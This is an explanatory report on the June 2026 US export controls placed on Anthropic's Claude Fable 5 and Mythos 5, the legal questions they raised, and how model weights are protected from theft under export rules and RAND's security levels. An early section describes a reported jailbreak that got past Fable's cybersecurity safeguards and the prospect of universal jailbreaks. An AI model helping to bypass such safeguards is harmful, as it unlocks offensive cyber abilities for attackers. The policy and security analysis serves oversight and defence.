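On 12 June 2026, Commerce restricted two AI models without using ECCN 4E091, which was still in the regulations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in a letter that it now needed a license to export or release Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Commerce let some users back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

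The June 2026 controls were the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public on 9 June, had safeguards meant to stop people using it for certain cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to a limited group of customers, so anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos.

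### The dispute over a jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude*. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak of Fable, meaning a way past the model's safeguards. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic itself had promoted the idea that Mythos was dangerous and asked for regulation. A senior official was harsher, blaming the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

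Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It also said that a demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass.

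Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of a model's cyber abilities. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but it expected someone eventually would. It planned to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and to monitor use closely enough to catch them, which was why it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

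According to thezvi, Fable's own model card recorded that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had demonstrated a substantial jailbreak and was making progress toward a universal one. Anthropic's account leaves this out. The institute's result doesn't show that Amazon's finding was serious, but it makes the government's worry about the safeguards more reasonable.

Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings as saying that the testers were asking "questions normal defenders would ask AI". Defenders looking for a flaw to repair start with the same question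 as attackers looking for one to exploit, so a safeguard that blocks attackers also hinders defenders.

Outsiders had little means of settling the matter. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that almost everything known about the finding came secondhand, much of it from parties with a stake in the outcome. The amount of warning is also in dispute. Sacks described a request that Amodei turned down, and Politico reported several calls between Amodei and senior officials. But according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source familiar with the company said that it had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not previously heard of a national security threat.

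### How an is-informed letter works

An is-informed letter is faster than a new entry on the Commerce Control List because the license requirement applies to the company immediately. The public has no chance to comment on the letter and usually never sees it.

Earlier letters mostly concerned chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. They typically named customers that might be involved in weapons work, and BIS often followed them with public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign customer of two products. It required the company to obtain a separate license through BIS's online system and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It was to stay in force until BIS changed or withdrew it in another letter.

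The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that this letter had not gone through interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether the letter followed a call from Amazon's chief executive, he said Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, does that kind of assessment.

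The administration prefers voluntary rules, and an executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government new models before release. Kessler testified that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the arrangement. This makes it less voluntary than the order suggests, since a company that declines cannot know in advance what might bring a letter.

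The secrecy drew objections from people who disagree about AI regulation. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control the administration's fastest and "least answerable" instrument. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set by statute.

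### The two laws behind the letter

Lawyers writing in the first few days had to guess at the letter's legal basis. Just Security suggested it was BIS's power over exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited two different provisions.

One legal authority was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia.

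Accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story printed in The Straits Times, says that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, cites a Reuters report that he pointed to possible misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Both accounts could be right, because citing section 744.22(b) implies a risk of that kind, but Lutnick seems to have given no facts to support it.

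The section's focus on particular countries is hard to reconcile with a worldwide control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but it calls a license requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, unprecedented on these grounds. A defender of the letter could answer that a control limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade, because an intelligence officer can open an account from almost anywhere. But a worldwide control on foreigners would not prevent the officer from using an American's account.

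In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked what evidence there was of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to end the control. Kessler replied in July that is-informed letters need no interagency review, but his reply did not address the notice process in section 4817.

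BIS had a more transparent option. It can place an item with no entry of its own in a temporary classification, 0Y521, and publish the technical limits. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do this for models, so that every developer would know what worries the government.

### Did the control cover the weights, use through an API, or both?

The operative sentence in Lutnick's letter applied to "the Mythos or Fable models". The passages the press quoted don't mention weights or remote access. According to HEAL Security, the letter covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States.

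This wording easily covers the weights. Under the letter, Anthropic would have needed a license to copy them to its own server in Japan. If the weights count as technology, it would also have needed one to let an engineer on a work visa in San Francisco inspect them.

Whether the control covered remote use is a harder question, because the weights stay where they are. Anthropic read the letter as covering it, and Commerce's later conduct supports that reading. When Lutnick eased the control, he wrote that safeguards were now in place to let trusted partners "access" Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. These partners were customers, and there is no sign that Anthropic was giving them the weights, so in practice the control covered remote use as well as transfers of the weights.

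Most of the legal criticism concerns the control on remote use. Mayer Brown reads BIS's old advisory opinions on cloud computing to mean that remote use of software is also outside export control. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control remote use.

The deemed export rule also fits poorly. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology, and a Fable customer never sees the weights, architecture or code.

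Commerce might reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing to its models. Harvard Law Review answers that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with effort, and the deemed export rule still excludes object code. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may now be much easier, but the regulations do not make the control depend on how easy extraction is.

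*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable tells a user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer may itself be technology, and the user has certainly received it. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. But this theory justifies controlling dangerous answers. Justifying a ban on all foreign use also requires the claim that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. The letter also did not specify which controlled items the models could help someone develop.

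Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the EAR's exclusion for software already widely available. That argument seems weaker because Anthropic had never published Fable's weights, even though hundreds of millions of people could use the model.

No court had ruled on the control when it ended. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, asking a judge to vacate the directive. Commerce lifted the control a week later, which removed most of what the company wanted the judge to undo.

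### Who counted as a foreign person?

Under the ordinary deemed export rule, a researcher born in India who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, and needs a license only if the technology would need one to go to Canada. The June letter required a license for every country, so a British researcher and a Chinese researcher both needed one.

The controls depended on whether someone was a "foreign person", a term that excludes permanent residents as well as citizens. A Chinese citizen with a green card could have kept working on the models inside the United States, while a British colleague on an H-1B work visa could not. Anthropic's statement referred to "foreign nationals", which in ordinary speech includes green-card holders. Some commentators concluded that users would have to prove citizenship, but proof of permanent residence should have been enough.

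The letter required a license for exports "to any destination worldwide" as well as for releases to foreign persons. If remote use is an export, Anthropic would apparently have needed a license before letting an American citizen use Fable on a trip to Paris. Anthropic's summary of the letter does not mention Americans abroad.

### Complying inside a laboratory

A laboratory can identify which employees are foreign persons fairly easily, because American employers already have to check every new employee's right to work. Restricting what those employees can use is harder. Staff use models through coding tools and software agents that act for them, so blocking access to the weights would not be enough. Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers to look for every internal tool that might send requests to the controlled models, including through an alias or as a fallback when another model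 fails. It also told them to check on contractors and affiliates and to record when they cut off access. Anthropic would have had to do the same work with many more internal systems connected to its models.

The company could have applied for licenses for individual employees, but each application would have gone to the other departments for review. It could not have limited the work to citizens, because federal law generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents and refugees over their citizenship status, and the EAR exempt those same groups.

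Rozenshtein points out that the control might have kept out researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak. The unenforced 2025 entry had avoided this problem by exempting American companies' permanent staff, and it did not cover API use. The June letter had neither exception, so it was stricter than the rule the administration had abandoned as too burdensome.

### From a nationality test to a list of trusted partners

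Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff, and for organizations on an attached list and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the initial group as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on standards for releases, but it is unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

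The table shows whether the letters required a license, assuming that remote use counts as an export or release.

| User | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens and permanent residents in the United States | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's foreign staff, using Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's foreign staff, using Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Listed organizations' foreign staff, using Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No |
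| Other foreign users of either model | Yes | Yes | No |

The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Taken literally, it let Anthropic's foreign staff use the version with fewer safeguards but still required a license for the version with more safeguards. Commerce may have thought that Fable's general release was the bigger risk, but the result made little sense for people who worked on both.

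A nationality test proved unworkable for models offered to the general public. Americans in the United States never needed a license, but they lost both models because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which announced the end of the controls, Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A developer could build such a check, and the problem would be smaller for a product sold to a few hundred known companies. But nationality would still be a poor guide to the danger that worried officials. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak, and a British security engineer at a New York bank lost a tool for finding flaws in the bank's own software.

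The list of trusted partners replaced this test with a judgment about organizations. Foreign staff of an approved company could use Mythos 5, but an American company not on the list had to wait, even though its American employees did not need a license. OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement without a letter when, on the same day and at the government's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

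The case is weak evidence about whether a nationality rule would protect weights from theft. Officials worried about what users could make the models do, and nobody publicly alleged that anyone had copied the weights. The rule on Anthropic's staff was most relevant to theft, because some employees can handle the weights directly. Commerce lifted it for Mythos 5 after two weeks, which suggests that officials did not see foreign staff as the main danger.

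One report raised a concern closer to theft, suggesting that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill or reverse-engineer it. It relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the White House had never discussed the matter with the company. Anthropic already banned use of its products from within China, so a group that had gained access would have evaded that location-based restriction, and might well have evaded a nationality check by using someone else's account.

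## Does export control oblige a developer to guard its weights?

Export classification does not by itself require a developer to secure its weights. While ECCN 4E091 was in the regulations, a developer could have left an advanced model's weights on a poorly protected server in Virginia without breaking any export rule, as long as it did not send them abroad or reveal them to someone not allowed to receive them. The January 2025 rule required security only for weights stored abroad.

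### What counts as an export

The Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*) defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", or a deemed export inside the country. Keeping an item on a server is neither. The Bureau of Industry and Security also excludes transfers among the states, Puerto Rico and other American territories from exports, so a developer could have copied controlled weights from Virginia to Puerto Rico without a license or encryption.

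Potential access is not a release, so a foreign contractor who has permission to open a folder of weights but never does has not received them. A developer that gives far too many people access to its weights therefore does not violate export controls until someone who is not allowed to receive the weights opens them.

Export control improves security indirectly. A company with controlled technology has to know which of its foreign staff could see it, and many write a technology control plan that limits who may enter certain rooms and open certain files. This also limits what a dishonest employee can reach. The effect would have been small for American laboratories under 4E091, because the rule exempted their permanent foreign staff.

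### Is a hacked developer an exporter?

If hackers in Beijing copy a controlled weights file from an American server, the file has left the United States, so an export has occurred. But neither the definition of export nor that of release mentions theft, so whether the developer is responsible is a matter of interpretation.

The better reading is that the hackers are the exporters, because they took the file and transmitted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* also requires authorization for any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person", including through "access information" such as passwords and decryption keys. A hacker who logs in with a stolen password fits this description well.

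The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a similar view of leaks when it last rewrote these definitions, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). A commenter had pointed out that the definition of published material did not cover information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and replied that other laws address such cases.

A developer could not be sure of escaping liability. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company meant to break the rules, and the EAR forbid causing or permitting someone else's violation. If a developer had left its weights on an open server, BIS might argue that the developer had permitted their export. But permitting something usually means knowing about it and letting it happen, and the developer could reply that no export rule specified how to secure the server. BIS's case would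 be stronger if the developer had discovered the intrusion and left the connection open, or if an employee had knowingly given a foreign person the password.

Criminal liability is even less likely, because prosecutors must show that the violation was willful. The EAR also have no general equivalent of the 72-hour deadline for defense contractors to report a break-in, and telling BIS about a possible violation is usually voluntary. A developer worried about hackers has strong commercial reasons to spend on security, and the fear of an export penalty adds little.

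### Encrypted weights

The EAR's clearest incentive for security is that its definition of export excludes technology and software protected by end-to-end encryption. The data must stay encrypted from the sender's own secure network to the recipient's, and no third party, such as a cloud provider, can have the means to decrypt it. The State Department's arms-export rules have a similar provision, which would matter for weights on the Munitions List. According to JD Supra's comparison, the State Department's version sets a minimum strength comparable to 128-bit AES, a widely used encryption standard, and specifies that data crossing a country on the internet does not count as stored there.

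The provision lets a developer keep an encrypted backup of controlled weights with a cloud company in India without a license, as long as the company doesn't have the key. It is much less useful for running a model, because servers in India would have to decrypt the weights to answer customers' questions. The weights would then be in the country in usable form, and the developer would need a license or an exception.

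Encryption would also help a developer if hackers stole its weights. If they copied an encrypted file but not the key, the developer could argue that it had released no technology and had not intentionally stored anything in an embargoed country. That argument would be weaker if the developer kept the key on the same server, or if the hackers took the weights from the memory of a machine running the model.

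But the provision is an exemption, so a company can ignore it. A developer that never sends its weights abroad gains nothing under export law by encrypting them.

### Security conditions for data centers abroad

The 2025 rule did impose detailed security requirements as a condition for holding weights and large numbers of chips in other countries. It built on an older program for validated end users, foreign recipients that BIS vets in advance so that exporters don't need a license for each shipment. BIS opened the program to data centers in October 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported at the time that approval could come with new requirements for physical and logical (software-based) security.

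The January rule replaced this case-by-case approach with a standard list of conditions in supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the regulations, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* (VEU stands for "validated end user"). Some conditions protect weights, some protect chips, and some apply to the whole site.

| Paragraph | Condition | What it protects |
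|---|---|---|
| 4 | No transfer of advanced chips to blacklisted parties, or to companies in or from embargoed countries | Chips |
| 5–6 | Notice before moving chips between countries, and caps on the share of computing power abroad | Chips |
| 8 | Weights may be stored only in certain places, by certain owners | Weights |
| 10 | A count of chips at each site, twice a year | Chips |
| 13 | No ownership or influence linked to Macau or an embargoed country | The whole company |
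| 14 | Security controls, guards and a yearly outside check | The whole site |
| 14(a) | The highest federal security rating for weights | Weights |
| 14(c) | Procedures to prevent seizure | Chips |
| 15(c) | Dedicated devices and limits on outgoing data | Weights |
| 16–17 | Secure shipping and disposal | Chips |
| 18 | Vetting of staff | The whole site |

The first requirement for weights concerned location. A validated operator could keep controlled weights in any favored country. It could also keep them in most other countries, except Macau and embargoed countries such as China, if the site's owner or operator came from a favored country and the site met the requirements of paragraphs 14, 15 and 18.

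Paragraph 14 requires the security controls of FedRAMP High, which is stricter than the FedRAMP Moderate level required for cloud services that hold defense contractors' CUI. An accredited outside assessor must attest to compliance every year. The server area must have no windows, and the site needs either roving guards around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. BIS also borrowed a few sections of the Defense Department's construction standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence, and the ownership test in paragraph 13 comes partly from the manual for contractors that hold security clearances.

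Paragraph 15 contains the most specific protection. The operator must keep controlled weights on devices that no other organization uses, determine the data rate each interface needs, and cap the interface at that rate. If weights could leave through an interface within six months at that rate, the operator may offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API, such as one for running or fine-tuning the model.

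For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, the six-month line falls at about 63 kilobytes a second (10¹² bytes divided by roughly 15.8 million seconds). An ordinary gigabit connection is about 2,000 times faster and would move the whole file in a little over two hours. A customer receiving 50 tokens of text a second, at about four bytes per token, uses only 200 bytes a second, so it would take more than 300 such customers at once to reach the line. The supplement doesn't specify whether to count the size of the original file or of a compressed copy, which would be smaller and quicker to steal.

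The conditions for staff are more precise than the screening rule for CUI. The operator must check anyone with unescorted access against American sanctions lists. It should exclude people who have worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an embargoed country, or for a blacklisted organization, and must look more closely at people who have worked for companies based in those places. Screening under the supplement is based on employment and connections, so a Chinese citizen with no such history could pass. The operator does the vetting itself, without a government background investigation.

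The conditions for chips mostly addressed smuggling and diversion. American operators with the broadest form of approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Operators from other favored countries could put no more than 25% of theirs outside the favored group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. They also had to protect chips in transit and report a theft within 30 days. An inventory count can reveal a stolen chip but not copied weights, because the original stays in place. For weights, BIS therefore had to rely more on controlling access and monitoring what left the site.

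An operator that broke the conditions could lose its validated status or be refused chips and licenses. None of this was tested on weights. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, but eight months before that deadline Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The supplement was still in the regulations in August 2026. However, its main conditions on weights refer to models covered by 4E091, an entry that BIS removed in November.

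### Weights on American servers

BIS wanted the most advanced American weights to be stored abroad only under strict security, because a copy abroad carries extra risk. A foreign government might seize the machines, for example, or pressure local staff. The rule did little about the copies that developers already had in the United States.

If a developer served the same model from India and Virginia, the supplement would require the Indian site to have guards or alarms, vetted staff, a yearly outside assessment and a cap on outgoing data. Export law would require none of these in Virginia, although customers, insurers or government contracts might require some. A thief needs only one copy, so would probably target whichever site was easier to steal from.

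Paragraph 14 refers to the operator's data centers without limiting them to foreign ones. Read strictly, it might have required an American company that sought validated status to bring its domestic sites up to the same standard, though that reading goes beyond BIS's stated aim. A company that didn't want the status would have been unaffected either way.

A better argument is that the conditions would have improved security at home. A developer that had built output caps for its servers in India would probably use the same software in Virginia, because running two systems is expensive. The developer could, however, have avoided the conditions by keeping all its weights in the United States and serving foreign customers through an API, which the rule left unrestricted. This would have reduced the number of copies in risky places, but the easiest way to comply was therefore to keep the weights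 in the one country where export law set no security standard.

### Penalties for stealing weights

Export law can still punish someone who takes weights out of the country. The Export Control Reform Act sets the maximum penalties for export violations, and Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) gives the maximums for the two trade-secret offenses.

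| Offense | What prosecutors must prove, roughly | Maximum prison term per count | Maximum fine for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willful export violation | The export needed a license, and the defendant knew that the conduct was unlawful | 20 years | $1 million |
| Economic espionage | The defendant stole a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government | 15 years | $5 million |
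| Theft of trade secrets | The defendant stole a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, knowing that this would harm the owner | 10 years | $250,000 |

Without a criminal case, BIS can also fine a company up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can bar the company from exporting too.

Export law carries the longest prison term, and prosecutors don't have to connect the thief with a foreign government. These are probably the best argument that an export classification helps protect weights. But the offense depends on a license requirement. Now that 4E091 is gone, an engineer who took a commercial model's weights to a company in China that was neither blacklisted nor working for the military would probably have committed trade-secret theft but no export offense.

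Unlike export law, trade-secret law protects weights wherever the thief takes them. It also gives the owner more reason to invest in security, because it requires reasonable measures to keep the weights secret.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-known American prosecution for stealing AI technology, that of Linwei Ding, relied on trade-secret law. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

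The trade secrets in Ding's case covered Google's data centers for training and running AI, not a model. They included details of its custom Tensor Processing Unit chips, systems built on graphics processors, networking cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

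In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts he faced, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his order, in which he found too little evidence that Ding, when he copied the files, knew or intended that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. Some of the most suggestive evidence dates from after the copying, such as Ding's application to a Chinese government talent program months later, in late 2023.

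The trade-secret convictions stood. In the August order, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but at sentencing on 1 September he called it systematic and brazen. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). Chhabria gave Ding a day less than twelve months, above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). He also ordered two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports disagree about the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000.

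Ding's sentence was a small fraction of the ten-year maximum for each count. Other thieves have received longer terms, including an engineer who got 46 months for stealing secrets about sensors that detect missile launches, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

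Stricter export controls on Google's technology would probably not have stopped Ding from obtaining it. He had become a lawful permanent resident in 2021, before the copying began, so the deemed export rule did not treat him as a foreign person and Google needed no license to show him anything. Copying files to a personal cloud account isn't necessarily an export. If he had taken model weights in the same way, he would have violated export law only once he sent them abroad or showed them to a foreign person, and by then Google would have lost control of them.

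## Would these safeguards stop a capable thief?

The CUI rules and the 2025 export rule's storage conditions list safeguards but seldom specify which thieves those safeguards should stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the nonprofit research organization RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and describes the security a developer would need against each class, as security levels SL1 to SL5.

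### Five kinds of attacker, five security levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Main defenses it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Access limits and logs, multifactor authentication, storage mostly with ordinary cloud providers |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, checks for stray copies, hardware security keys, an outside penetration test |
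| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | A few central storage sites, interfaces that make copying hard, two-person approval, an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, protection of weights in use, vetting of investors |
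| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formally verified hardware, very few suppliers |

Each security level (SL) includes everything in the levels below it. The top three also require independent layers of defense, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it would still protect the weights if all the others failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails they treat the whole system as insecure.

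RAND intends the levels as rough guides, not a formal standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Even a developer that reaches the right level can lose its weights, because the levels describe what is likely to happen in one operation. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 SL4-class operations a year. If ten such operations targeted the same developer, and its defenses had a 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40%, assuming the attempts are independent.

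SL5 is still partly a plan. In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could reach it yet, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for AI data centers, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models that strictly separates the parts of the system and uses hardware that passes data in only one direction. Its designers believe developers could start building such centers with proven technology. They recommend them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use, because the centers would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access.

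### Where the three baselines fall

RAND includes several government standards in its levels. For example, a developer at SL3 should have implemented the measures in SP 800-171, but implementing them is not enough to reach SL3. RAND did not rate any of the three baselines below as a whole, so the placements in the third column are interpretations based on comparing each baseline's requirements with the levels.

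| Baseline | What RAND places on the scale | Interpretation: level it reaches alone | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-171 | Its measures are one part of SL3 | About SL2, with gaps | It covers access, logs, encryption and multifactor authentication, but it does not keep weights off laptops or require an outside penetration test |
| SP 800-171 plus SP 800-172 | The measures of CMMC Level 3, which include 24 of the 35 in SP 800-172, are one part of SL3 | Between SL2 and SL3 | It adds constant monitoring, searches for intruders and yearly penetration tests, but no interfaces designed to prevent copying of weights |
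| 2025 conditions for storage abroad | FedRAMP High, one of the conditions, is one part of SL4 | About SL3, with a few SL4 measures | They include dedicated devices, caps on outgoing data, guards and staff vetting, but apparently no independent layers or protection of weights in use |

On this interpretation, none of the three would reliably stop a standard operation by a leading state's hackers. They would do better against criminals, and SP 800-171 should defeat most opportunists if the company follows it. The Defense Department's audits suggest that many contractors did not follow it, so their protection was probably weaker than the table implies.

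SP 800-172 ranks lower here than its purpose might suggest. NIST wrote it to counter advanced persistent threats, which often work for states, but RAND expected the measures in CMMC Level 3 to be useful against persistent attackers who do not work for a state. The Defense Department also left two requirements out of Level 3 that resemble parts of SL3, dual authorization and enhanced staff screening.

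The 2025 conditions come closest to a standard written for weights, but their limit on outgoing data was loose. An operator had to restrict an interface to a narrow API only if the weights could leave through it within six months. For staff who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. An interface just slow enough to avoid the 2025 restriction could carry about 200 times RAND's limit.

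The scale mostly assumes that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights secretly. RAND warns that a company will find it much harder to protect its weights from the intelligence services of the country it operates in, if those services are willing to use the state's power at home. A data center abroad could therefore meet every condition in the 2025 rule and still be exposed to its host government.

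### What general data rules leave out

Most rules for sensitive information have to work for documents, which people need to read. Very few people need to read a weights file, because customers need only the model's answers and most staff need only to run the model or train it further. The file is also very large. Both facts help a defender, but SP 800-171 makes little use of them.

SP 800-171 broadly covers many of the controls on a separate RAND list for model weights, including encryption, role-based access, software updates, badges and guards. Other items on the list are more specific to weights, such as keeping them off local devices, isolating their storage and maintaining a central inventory of models in use.

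Every copy of the weights is another place to steal them from. SP 800-171 lets a contractor keep any number of copies as long as each is on a protected system. At SL3, employees cannot make extra copies for convenience, and several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each new copy. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people be able to make copies and no more than 50 have direct access to weights on an isolated network. Some of the experts thought the number with access had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a sharp cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

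A developer can let staff and customers use a model through software that never shows them the weights. Customers send text and receive the model's answer. Researchers who fine-tune the model need more access, but they can still send in data and receive results without reading the weights. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, so some researchers would have to change how they work.

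Where researchers must run arbitrary code, the developer can limit how much data comes out. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte file, and 50 people would need 20 months. But a less precise copy or only part of the file might still be useful, so RAND advises developers to assume that the file is at least ten times smaller than it is. The group of 50 would then need only two months. The limit gives the developer time to notice a theft, but only if someone is monitoring the traffic. Some experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do little except obstruct legitimate work.

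Ordinary servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a protected area of the processor. The processor can also prove to the owner which software is running there before the owner releases the key. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. RAND reported that in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for large commercial services, but includes it in SL4 where it is available. SP 800-171 does not require it.

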